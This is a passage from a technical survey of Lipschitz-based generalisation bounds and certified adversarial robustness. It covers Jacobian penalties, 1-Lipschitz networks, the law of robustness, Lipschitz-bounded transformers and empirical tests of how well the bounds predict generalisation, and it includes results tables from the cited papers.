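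Theorem 4.1 is hard to use for a particular network. Checking its assumption of zero robust error requires certificates for the training examples, because failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Similarly, searching the region for the maximum in $\kappa_i^{\text{adv}}$ gives only a lower bound on it. Because $\kappa_i^{\text{adv}}$ is never smaller than $\kappa_i$, the theorem's bound is never better than the ordinary one, which needed about $10^{11}$ examples in the favourable twenty-layer case.

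### A theory of Jacobian penalties

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, start from a penalty used in training. They approximate the worst loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ by extending the slope at $x$ in a straight line. If the loss changes at a rate of at most $c$ as the scores change, and $J(x)$ is the Jacobian from the input to the scores, the approximation is at most

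$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,c\,\|J(x)\|_F\;\le\;\ell(x)+\frac\varepsilon2+\frac{\varepsilon c^2}2\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

They drop the constant $\varepsilon/2$ and multiply the last term by an adjustable factor to get a surrogate for the robust loss. They minimise this surrogate in training, and their main theorems bound its generalisation gap.

A bound on the surrogate does not bound the robust error, because the straight-line approximation can greatly overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. At $x=1$, the tanh network has a margin of 1.928 and a slope of 0.283, so a straight line would reach the boundary at a distance of 6.8, but the true distance is 1. Theorem 4.1 avoids this problem by taking the worst point in the region.

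The bound on the surrogate's gap applies only to networks whose average Jacobian norm on the training data is below some limit. This makes the class of networks depend on the data, a problem that Wei and Ma avoided by writing their limits into the loss. Wu and Li propose either treating the class as fixed for the given dataset or using the largest limit that any dataset would need, but in both cases, whether a network belongs to the class still depends on its Jacobians at the training inputs.

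Another step requires the Jacobian norm of a ReLU network to change gradually as the weights change. Wu and Li assume only that no ReLU input is exactly zero, which isn't enough because a tiny change in the weights can still switch a unit on or off if its input is close to zero.

The bound is also too large to be informative. It grows like $\sqrt{P/n}$ for $P$ weights and $n$ examples, which is about 10 in Wu and Li's experiment, and the bound multiplies this by 12 and several other factors.

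Wu and Li's experiment is more encouraging. They trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked it with changes to the input of length up to 0.5.

| | No penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared Jacobian norm | 1,280 | 3.1 |
| Test accuracy | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| Test accuracy under attack | 69.2% | 87.6% |
| Training accuracy under attack | 81.8% | 98.9% |

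The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank only from 12.6 to 11.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement in test accuracy under attack came from greater robustness on the training images, which a theory of the generalisation gap does not explain. These figures also depend on one attack method, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

### What usable certificates look like

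Certificates large enough to matter come from constraints built into the network. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Brau and colleagues stress that the constraint is not enough by itself. Without training that enlarges the margins, the certificates would be correct but close to zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues enlarge the margins by adding $\sqrt2\,cK$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so that the correct class has to win by enough to certify a radius of $c$. If $c$ is too large, the network does best by giving every input the same scores.

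In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report some of the strongest results so far for networks that are Lipschitz by design. They compare their network with several earlier ones, including BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). The usual test radius is 36/255 (about 0.14), and the table also gives results at 108/255 (about 0.42). CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

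| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

A radius of 0.14 is nearly 1,700 times the 0.000084 from the augmented loss, but it is still a small change to an image. Within that radius, an attacker can change one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of its 255 steps, or all of them by about two thirds of a step each. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at that radius and an ordinary accuracy of 41.0 per cent.

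Extra training data accounts for part of these results. All the CIFAR figures in the table, and BRONet's ImageNet figure, come from models trained partly on artificially generated images. Without those images, BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14 is 70.6 per cent instead of 78.3. LipNeXt's ImageNet result relies instead on a larger model, which has about 2 billion weights compared with BRONet's 86 million.

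Brau and colleagues give 74 per cent as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on adversarial inputs. That figure is not comparable with those in the table because it measures resistance to known attacks, without a proof that no better attack exists. Those attacks may also change every pixel value by a small fixed amount instead of limiting the total length of the change.

Even a proved certificate depends on the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that figure allows. Another source of error is a common method of estimating spectral norms that approaches the true value from below,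 so stopping it early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a radius. Hu and colleagues avoid that estimate by keeping their weight matrices orthogonal, which preserves the length of every vector. However, they train in low-precision arithmetic and correct the accumulated errors only once per pass through the data, so their certificates depend on how accurately the arithmetic keeps the layers' constants at 1.

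## Can the network itself be made Lipschitz without raising the training loss?

Lipschitz augmentation changes only the loss used in a proof, so the trained network keeps the same worst-case Lipschitz constant. Lowering the constant of the network itself while keeping its training loss the same is more ambitious. For the 0-1 loss, this is always possible but doesn't make the network more robust. For losses that depend on the size of the scores, whether this is possible depends on the data and the size of the network.

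### Dividing the scores by a constant

Suppose a network $g$ has worst-case Lipschitz constant $K$. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that $g/K$ has constant 1 and makes the same decision at every input, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest. This only requires rescaling the last layer. We rarely know $K$ exactly, but dividing by any upper bound on it gives a constant of at most 1.

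The division makes the network no harder to attack, because the decision boundary doesn't move and every adversarial input still works. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.8 and $K=2$, the certified radius was 0.28. Halving the scores reduces the margin to 0.4 and the constant to 1, so the radius is still $0.4/\sqrt2 \approx 0.28$.

The 0-1 loss also stays the same. The ramp loss stays the same only if we shrink $\gamma$ by the same factor as the scores. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1, halving the scores in the example raises the ramp loss from 0.2 to 0.6.

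Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the size of the scores. For two classes, a network needs only one score, whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin $m$ is this score times the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. At a margin of 10, the loss is about 0.00005. Dividing the score by $K=100$ leaves every decision unchanged, but it reduces this margin to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.64, barely better than the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero.

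We can undo this increase by changing the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a number $\tau$, the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy, which becomes $\log(1+e^{-\tau m})$. If we divide the scores by $K$ and set $\tau=K$, we recover the original loss exactly, but we have only moved the factor $K$ from the network into the loss. They attribute the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are inaccurate partly to the usual default of $\tau=1$. With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million weights reached 88.2 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

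At a fixed temperature, a limit on the Lipschitz constant keeps the cross-entropy above zero. Suppose two training inputs with opposite labels are a distance $D$ apart. The scores at the two inputs differ by at most $KD$, so the two margins add up to at most $KD$. The average loss on the pair is lowest when the margins are equal, and is therefore at least

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau KD/2}\big).$$

With $K$, $D$ and $\tau$ all equal to 1, this is 0.47. Raising $\tau$ to 10 reduces it to 0.007, but no finite $\tau$ makes it zero. The same inequality shows that $K$ must grow without limit if training drives the cross-entropy towards zero at a fixed temperature. Béthune and colleagues prove that this happens in unconstrained networks.

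A very low temperature causes a different problem. As $\tau$ approaches zero, minimising the cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average margin, so a few examples with large margins can outweigh many wrong predictions. Béthune and colleagues show that, even when the two classes do not overlap, every classifier that maximises the average margin can have an error rate close to one half.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still memorise its training data. An appendix to *Pay attention to your loss* describes a 1-Lipschitz network, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on CIFAR-100 with all the labels replaced by random ones. It reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on these labels, although nobody can predict random labels for new images. The network could also have positive certified radii on its training images, since a classifier can be robust around an example up to half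 the distance to the nearest example with a different label. Robustness on the training data therefore does not guarantee good performance on new data.

### When a smooth function can match the scores

Suppose we want a smoother function that gives exactly the same scores as the network on every training input. Such a function would preserve any loss that depends only on the scores, including the cross-entropy at its original temperature.

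Let $v_i$ be the network's score at the training input $x_i$, taking one score for simplicity. No function with these values can have a Lipschitz constant below the steepest slope between two training points,

$$K_0=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{|v_i-v_j|}{\|x_i-x_j\|}.$$

The Lipschitz extension theorem, due to McShane and Whitney, states that some function reaches this limit. One such function is

$$f(x)=\min_i\big(v_i+K_0\|x-x_i\|\big).$$

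At the training input $x_j$, the $j$-th entry equals $v_j$. Every other entry is at least $v_j$ there, because the slope between any two training points is at most $K_0$. So the minimum is $f(x_j)=v_j$. Each entry changes at a rate of at most $K_0$, so their minimum does too.

Take two training points, with value $-1$ at $x=0$ and value 1 at $x=4$. Then $K_0=2/4=0.5$, and

$$f(x)=\min\big(-1+0.5|x|,\;1+0.5|x-4|\big).$$

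This gives $-1$ at 0, 0 at 2 and 1 at 4, as required. At $x=-6$ it gives 2, so it predicts the positive class, although the nearest training point is negative. Another extension takes the maximum of $v_i-K_0\|x-x_i\|$. It has the same training values and the same constant, but at $x=-6$ it gives $-4$. A low constant and an unchanged training loss therefore do not determine the predictions on new inputs.

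For a network with several scores, Kirszbraun's theorem gives the same result with Euclidean lengths in place of absolute values. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses McShane's version to study attacks. It extends a function from the possible inputs to all the points an attacker could reach, without increasing the function's Lipschitz constant or range.

By the theorem, we can replace any trained network with a function that has the same training loss and the lowest worst-case constant possible for those scores. For example, we can replace the earlier function $x+1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, whose training inputs all lie between 0 and 1, with one that has constant 1 instead of 1001. But the formula for $f$ contains the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, this is 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, plus their scores, or about 154 million numbers for a function with one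 output.

The limit $K_0$ can also be high. If two images only 0.1 apart need scores of 1 and $-1$, then $K_0$ is at least 20. When the difference comes from label errors, matching it makes the function needlessly steep. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) therefore replaces the observed values with fitted values that stay close to them but vary less. In the example, fitting 0.5 and $-0.5$ halves the constant to 10, but raises the squared error at each point from 0 to 0.25.

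In *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (2020), Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti minimise the Lipschitz constant subject to a cap on the expected loss. They consider all Lipschitz functions, not just those a particular network can represent. They show that the lowest possible constant for a given cap depends only on the loss function and the data distribution, and that reducing it further must raise the loss above the cap. In an experiment with a two-class pattern on a square, classification confidence rose with the permitted constant and then levelled off.

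### Smooth fits need many parameters

A network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the smooth function that the extension theorem provides. In general, $n$ adjustable parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Their law of robustness states that, with high probability, every function in a class with $p$ parameters that fits the training data better than the noise allows has a worst-case Lipschitz constant of at least about

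$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the average variance of the label once the input is known, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the average squared error on the training data lies below $\sigma^2$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon/\sigma=1$, a network with 10,000 parameters has a constant of at least about 10. A constant near 1 takes a million parameters.

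The law requires several conditions. The labels lie between $-1$ and 1, and the inputs do not fully determine them, so $\sigma^2$ is positive. The parameters have at most polynomial size, and the function changes at a bounded rate as they change. The number of dimensions is large compared with a quantity that depends on $\varepsilon$. The inputs also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of them. Formally, for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

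$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

for some fixed constant $c$. Points drawn uniformly from a sphere satisfy this condition, as do suitably scaled bell-curve distributions. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

Suppose coin flips decide whether each label is $1$ or $-1$, and one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is chosen before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be close to $1$ on a substantial share of inputs and close to $-1$ on another. For at least one of these values, the probability that the function is close to it on a random input is therefore at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half the examples need that value, so the function fits all $n$ labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. For a class of $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A class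 with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a finite class with $\log N\approx p$, up to a logarithmic factor. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

We can also derive the law from a generalisation bound. No function can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, so a function with a training error of $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has a generalisation gap of at least $\varepsilon$. Bubeck and Sellke bound the gap by a quantity proportional to $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, apart from logarithms and terms that do not depend on $L$, so a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ requires a large $L$. This reverses the argument of the earlier sections, which used small Lipschitz constants to prove that the gap is small.

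Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so we can place a bump at each training input whose height is the input's label and which falls smoothly to zero by a distance of 1. The sum of the bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$ or $d$, and specifying the sum takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

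The 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels does not contradict the law, because it only had to give the correct class the highest score, while the law is about fitting the labels' values. If a network fits labels of $1$ and $-1$ exactly and we divide its output by 100, every decision stays correct but the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.98. The noise level is 1, so $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.02 and the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes very weak. The law does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that this may help explain why stopping early improves robustness.

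A low Lipschitz constant does not make a network that fits noise robust on new data. More and colleagues consider attacks of length $\rho$ on a function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 1, the training error without an attack is 0.5, and $L\rho=0.1$. The squared error under attack is then at most $(\sqrt{0.5}+0.1)^2\approx0.65$ on the training data, but at least 1 on new data, because the noise alone contributes an error of 1.

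### Which conditions the law needs

The limit on parameter size is necessary in general. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter, which can be as large as $2^{2^d}$ and in effect selects one function from an enormous list. The network fits at least three quarters of an exponentially large set of random labels, yet its Lipschitz constant grows only like $d^{3/2}$, far below the law's lower bound.

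For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size when the activation is piecewise linear, like the ReLU. Any such network with $m$ hidden units that fits $n$ examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, apart from one logarithmic factor. A fit with a small constant therefore needs about one hidden unit per example. The proof uses the kink that each ReLU unit creates along a flat surface. At most points of that surface, no other unit has a kink, so the slope jumps by an amount set by that unit's weights. A function with constant $L$ cannot have a jump larger than $2L$, so we can rewrite any network with a small constant to have bounded weights, however large they were originally. Smooth activations have no kinks, so the argument does not carry over to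 them directly.

Without assuming isoperimetry, Wu, Huang and Zhang's *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound for any inputs in a bounded region, but the bound lacks the factor $d$ and is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters, but for MNIST $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.014.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows extreme inputs to be more common. The original rate still holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. In more than 61 dimensions, this excludes networks with $nd$ parameters. For larger networks, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls to about $n\sqrt d/p$, so a constant near 1 might take only $n\sqrt d$ parameters.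 For a dataset the size of MNIST, that is 1.7 million parameters instead of the 47 million given by $nd$. Peter also constructs examples where the bound weakens this way, but only for extremely large numbers of parameters.

For deep networks, Bubeck and Sellke prove a version of the law in which $p$ is multiplied by the depth. They can replace the depth with the logarithm of the largest permitted product of the layers' norms. If that product grows only polynomially, depth has almost no effect on the law.

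Bubeck and Sellke speculatively compare the law with real data. They assume that MNIST has between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The law then requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In training experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 per cent to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 million. For ImageNet, a similar estimate gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The LipNeXt model from the previous section, with about 2 billion weights, is below that range. But these experiments measure robustness on test images, while the law relates the training error to the worst-case constant, and nobody knows the noise level or the effective dimension of these datasets precisely.

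### What a hard limit costs a transformer

The law gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, but training may not find a network that comes close to it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tested how much performance a language model loses when every layer's Lipschitz constant has an upper limit.

An ordinary transformer has no finite worst-case Lipschitz constant, because its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their slopes can grow without limit. Newhouse and colleagues bounded attention's constant by scaling these products down and calculating how large the values entering each layer can become. They also removed LayerNorm, which rescales vectors to a standard size and can be very steep for small ones. They replaced ordinary residual connections, which can double the constant at every layer,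 with a weighted average of each block's input and output. In a network of $N$ layers, the weights are $(N-1)/N$ and $1/N$, and the average has a constant of at most 1 if the block does. After each training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

The models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly in held-out text. The loss is the cross-entropy on that text.

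| Cap on weight norms | Upper bound on Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

The 10-Lipschitz model's loss is 1.77 higher than the baseline's, so it typically gives the correct token about one-sixth the probability. These losses were measured on held-out text, but the training loss probably rose by a similar amount, because the models were trained on only a small part of a very large dataset and had little chance to memorise it. A Lipschitz model matched the baseline only with four times as many training tokens and a Lipschitz bound too large to guarantee anything.

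The bound of $10^{264}$ comes from multiplying worst cases from layer to layer. With a cap of 16, a block with two weight matrices can magnify a change about 227 times, and the bound for an attention block also grows with the size of the values entering it. The largest activation measured in this model was only 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's, and Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. Nobody has measured the model's true constant, and small activations are only indirect evidence, because a function with small values can still have steep slopes.

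Dividing the final scores by $10^{264}$ would make this model 1-Lipschitz too, without changing its predictions. Comparing Lipschitz constants is therefore useful only if we also compare the size of the scores or the loss, as in the table.

Capping the weights did let the modified transformer train stably without LayerNorm, whereas it failed to train with neither. Tight bounds also hurt the performance of smaller models much less. A transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's works, reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On CIFAR-10, they trained two simple networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 to the same accuracy, about 45 per cent. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

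### Penalising the product of the layers' constants

A penalty can bring the product of the layers' constants close to the true constant, as Kuang and colleagues show in a March 2026 version of their paper, titled *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*. They minimise

$$\text{training loss}+\lambda\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To check the result, they search for pairs of inputs between which the network is as steep as possible. The steepest slope they find is a lower bound on the true constant, and the product is an upper bound.

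| | Iris, no penalty | Iris, with penalty | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 179.21 | 5.84 | 187.32 | 5.69 |
| Steepest slope found | 105.74 | 5.84 | 58.99 | 5.18 |
| Error on test data | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.70% | 1.41% |

With the penalty, the product was within 10 per cent of the true constant on MNIST and indistinguishable from it on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. The true constant fell at least tenfold on both datasets.

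The bound becomes tight because networks that compute the same function can have very different products, and the penalty favours those with a small one. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a chain of square matrices that together leave every input unchanged, the product reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. In their MNIST network, the penalty also made the matrices stretch different directions more evenly. They also replaced the usual activation with a sine and cosine pair, whose two parts are never flat at the same point. In deeper networks, the penalty produced most of the improvement.

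The penalty did raise the training loss. On Iris, the loss rose from 0.0001 to 0.054, and training accuracy fell from 100 to 98.3 per cent. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 5.84 must give similar scores to nearly identical flowers, so its cross-entropy cannot approach zero if their labels differ. Test loss fell from 0.47 to 0.09, which suggests that the network without the penalty had overfitted. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the error rate under attacks of length 0.5 from 13.0 to 4.9 per cent. These networks are far smaller than the 145-million-parameter transformers, and Kuang and colleagues did not test whether the penalty works as well at that scale.

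## How do the bounds and the penalties perform on real networks?

The bounds from Lipschitz augmentation are far too large to predict a real network's error rate. But some quantities in these bounds behave as the theory suggests, and training methods that aim to reduce those quantities have lowered test error on standard image datasets.

### The size of the bound

We can evaluate Theorem 1.1, the simplified version of Wei and Ma's bound, for a network with ten weight matrices and 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10. If the margin, the largest hidden-layer norm and the largest interlayer Jacobian norm are all 1, the factor $\sigma/\gamma+r^3\sigma^2$ is 1,001. Dividing it by $\sqrt{50{,}000}$ gives about 4.5, so the bound is uninformative even before we include the weights.

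The weights make it much larger. If the norms $\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ and $\|W_i\|_{1,1}$ are also 1 for every matrix, each of the two brackets containing them equals $11^{3/2}$, or about 36.5, and the whole bound is about 180. These norms are far larger for real matrices. For the random 512-by-512 matrix described earlier, they are about 512 and 9,200. Ten such matrices raise the bound to about 200,000, even if $\sigma$ stays at 1. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

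*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous, meaning too large to rule anything out. It lists Wei and Ma's among those that nobody can compute because they depend on intractable universal constants. Following the proof line by line would probably yield the constants, but the bound would still be far above 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list bounds below 1 by Dziugaite and Roy for MNIST and by Zhou and colleagues for ImageNet. Both methods add random noise to the weights and optimise the network further, and Zhou and colleagues also compress it, so neither bound applies to the network as originally trained.

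### BatchNorm and depth

A bound that is too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the true error. Wei and Ma tested this for the leading part of theirs, which contains hidden-layer norms, Jacobian norms and margins but no indicator terms. They trained a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10. One copy used BatchNorm, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of training examples, and the other did not. For each training image they computed

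$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\|h_i(x)\|\,\|J_i(x)\|}{\gamma(x)},$$

where $h_i(x)$ holds the values after the $i$-th of the network's three main blocks, $J_i(x)$ is the Jacobian from those values to the output, and $\gamma(x)$ is the margin.

The 100 largest per-image sums were far higher for the network without BatchNorm. That network also had a higher test error, 6.65 per cent instead of 4.43, so the leading term and the test error changed in the same direction. But this is only one pair of networks. BatchNorm changes training in many ways, so it could have reduced both the sum and the error without the smaller sum causing the lower error. Each sum uses the norms and margin of a single image, whereas Theorem 7.1 uses the worst values over the whole training set and would give a larger number.

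The second measurement concerns depth. Wei and Ma trained WideResNets with 10, 16, 22 and 28 layers and compared

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i\max_x\|h_i(x)\|\,\max_x\|J_i(x)\|\qquad\text{with}\qquad\frac1\gamma\prod_i\|W_i\|,$$

where the maxima run over the training images, $i$ runs over all the layers, and $\gamma$ is the smallest positive margin. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, to make sure that the networks fitted every training image. They also merged each BatchNorm step into the neighbouring weight matrix before computing the product. The sum was much smaller than the product and appeared to scale well with depth, although they plotted only one network for each depth.

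This supports an important assumption of the theory, that measured norms can stay moderate in deep networks, but it does not show that the full bound scales well. The sum uses only Jacobians into the output, while the indicator terms depend on the Jacobians of every run of consecutive layers and can be much larger than the part Wei and Ma plotted. For a chain of 28 weight matrices with every norm equal to 1, the leading part of the first matrix's Lipschitz constant is 1, while the indicator part is 14,616 even without its constant of 18.

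### More training data can make a norm-based bound worse

More training data usually reduces a network's test error, so a bound that explains the error should fall too, ideally at the same rate. Nagarajan and Kolter found that norm-based bounds can rise instead. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes $m$. They stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of its training images with a margin of at least 10. After training, they evaluated two bounds that contain the product of spectral norms, including the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

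With weight updates after every image, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but both bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With batches of 32 images, the bounds fell, but more slowly than the error. The table shows the effect of ten times as much data at these rates.

| Images per update | Effect on the bounds | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplied by about 4.8 | Divided by about 2.7 |
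| 32 | Divided by about 1.7 | Divided by about 2.8 |

The bounds contain a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, but the weight norms grew fast enough to outweigh it. With one image per update, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $m$, and the distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least like $m^{0.4}$. The stopping rule held the margin fixed, so larger margins could not offset this growth. Nagarajan and Kolter also tried the median margin, which rose with $m$, but the bounds still grew like $m^{0.48}$. The bounds fell for a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, but only like $m^{-0.066}$, while its test error fell like $m^{-0.35}$.

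Changing only the batch size could also move the bounds in the opposite direction from the test error. With 16,384 training images, larger batches reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches make the updates noisier, which moves the weights further from their starting point without making the predictions worse.

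They did not test Wei and Ma's bound. It replaces the product of spectral norms with measured quantities, which removes the fastest-growing factor, but it still contains the distance of each weight matrix from a reference matrix, usually the initial one. If that distance grew like $m^{0.4}$ and all the measured norms and margins stayed fixed, the main term would fall only like $m^{-0.1}$. Ten times as much data would then reduce the bound by about 20 per cent, while the test error fell by more than 60 per cent. Bounds based on the number of weights fall like $1/\sqrt m$, however large they are, because that number does not depend on the data.

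Nagarajan and Kolter trace the failure to uniform convergence, which means proving a bound for every network in a class at once. They construct three settings, including a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, in which gradient descent reaches a test error of at most some small $\varepsilon$. They then restrict the class as far as possible, to classifiers that training would produce and whose test error is at most $\varepsilon$. Even for this class, every uniform bound that limits the gap between training and test error in both directions is at least $1-\varepsilon$. So some classifier in the class, trained on one typical dataset $S'$, must be wrong on almost all of another typical dataset $S$, even though it is right on almost all new inputs.

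Augmenting the loss does not avoid this problem. The augmented loss is never below the original, so this classifier's average augmented loss on $S$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$. On $S'$, the average is 0 if the margins are large enough and every norm is within its limit. The expected augmented loss then differs from one of these averages by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. If the limits are the same for both datasets, a uniform bound on the augmented loss therefore can't fall much below 1/2, even though the true error is tiny.

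These settings are artificial, and nobody has proved that ordinary image classifiers behave the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that their result does not show whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

### Do the measures rank networks correctly?

We can also judge a bound by whether networks with larger bounds have larger generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for more than 40 quantities. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values for each, giving $3^7=2187$ combinations. For each combination, they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and stopped at a training loss of 0.01, because differences in training loss could otherwise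 have predicted the gap. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

The first score, Kendall's $\tau$, compares every pair of networks and takes the share that a measure ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A perfect measure scores 1, a random ranking scores about 0, and a measure that ranks every pair in the wrong order scores −1. The second score, $\Psi$, compares only networks that differ in a single setting, then averages over the seven settings. This keeps a measure from scoring well by tracking only one setting. For example, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362 on $\tau$ but only 0.11 on $\Psi$.

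| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

If we ignore ties, the spectral-norm bound ranked only about 23 per cent of pairs correctly, so reversing its ranking would have been fairly accurate. It did worst when only depth changed, with a score of −0.908, because the bound grows with depth while deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment. Wei and Ma's full bound would probably fail this part of the test too, because its indicator terms also grow with depth.

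The result for sharpness is more encouraging for the all-layer margin. Sharpness measures how little the weights need to change before the network makes mistakes on the training data. In the best version, Jiang and colleagues searched for the most damaging change, scaled to the size of each weight, and recorded how large it could be before the training error exceeded 10 per cent. It ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. Wei and Ma describe the all-layer margin as a kind of sharpness, but the success of sharpness is only indirect evidence for it, because the all-layer margin allows a different perturbation for each example, while sharpness applies one change of weights to the whole training set.

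Averages like these can also hide important failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that the scoring methods of Jiang and colleagues can obscure both the failures and the successes of a measure. They propose judging measures by distributional robustness instead, which requires a measure to work across different settings. A measure that ranked networks perfectly in nine settings and exactly backwards in a tenth would still average 0.8, but it could not explain in general why networks generalise.

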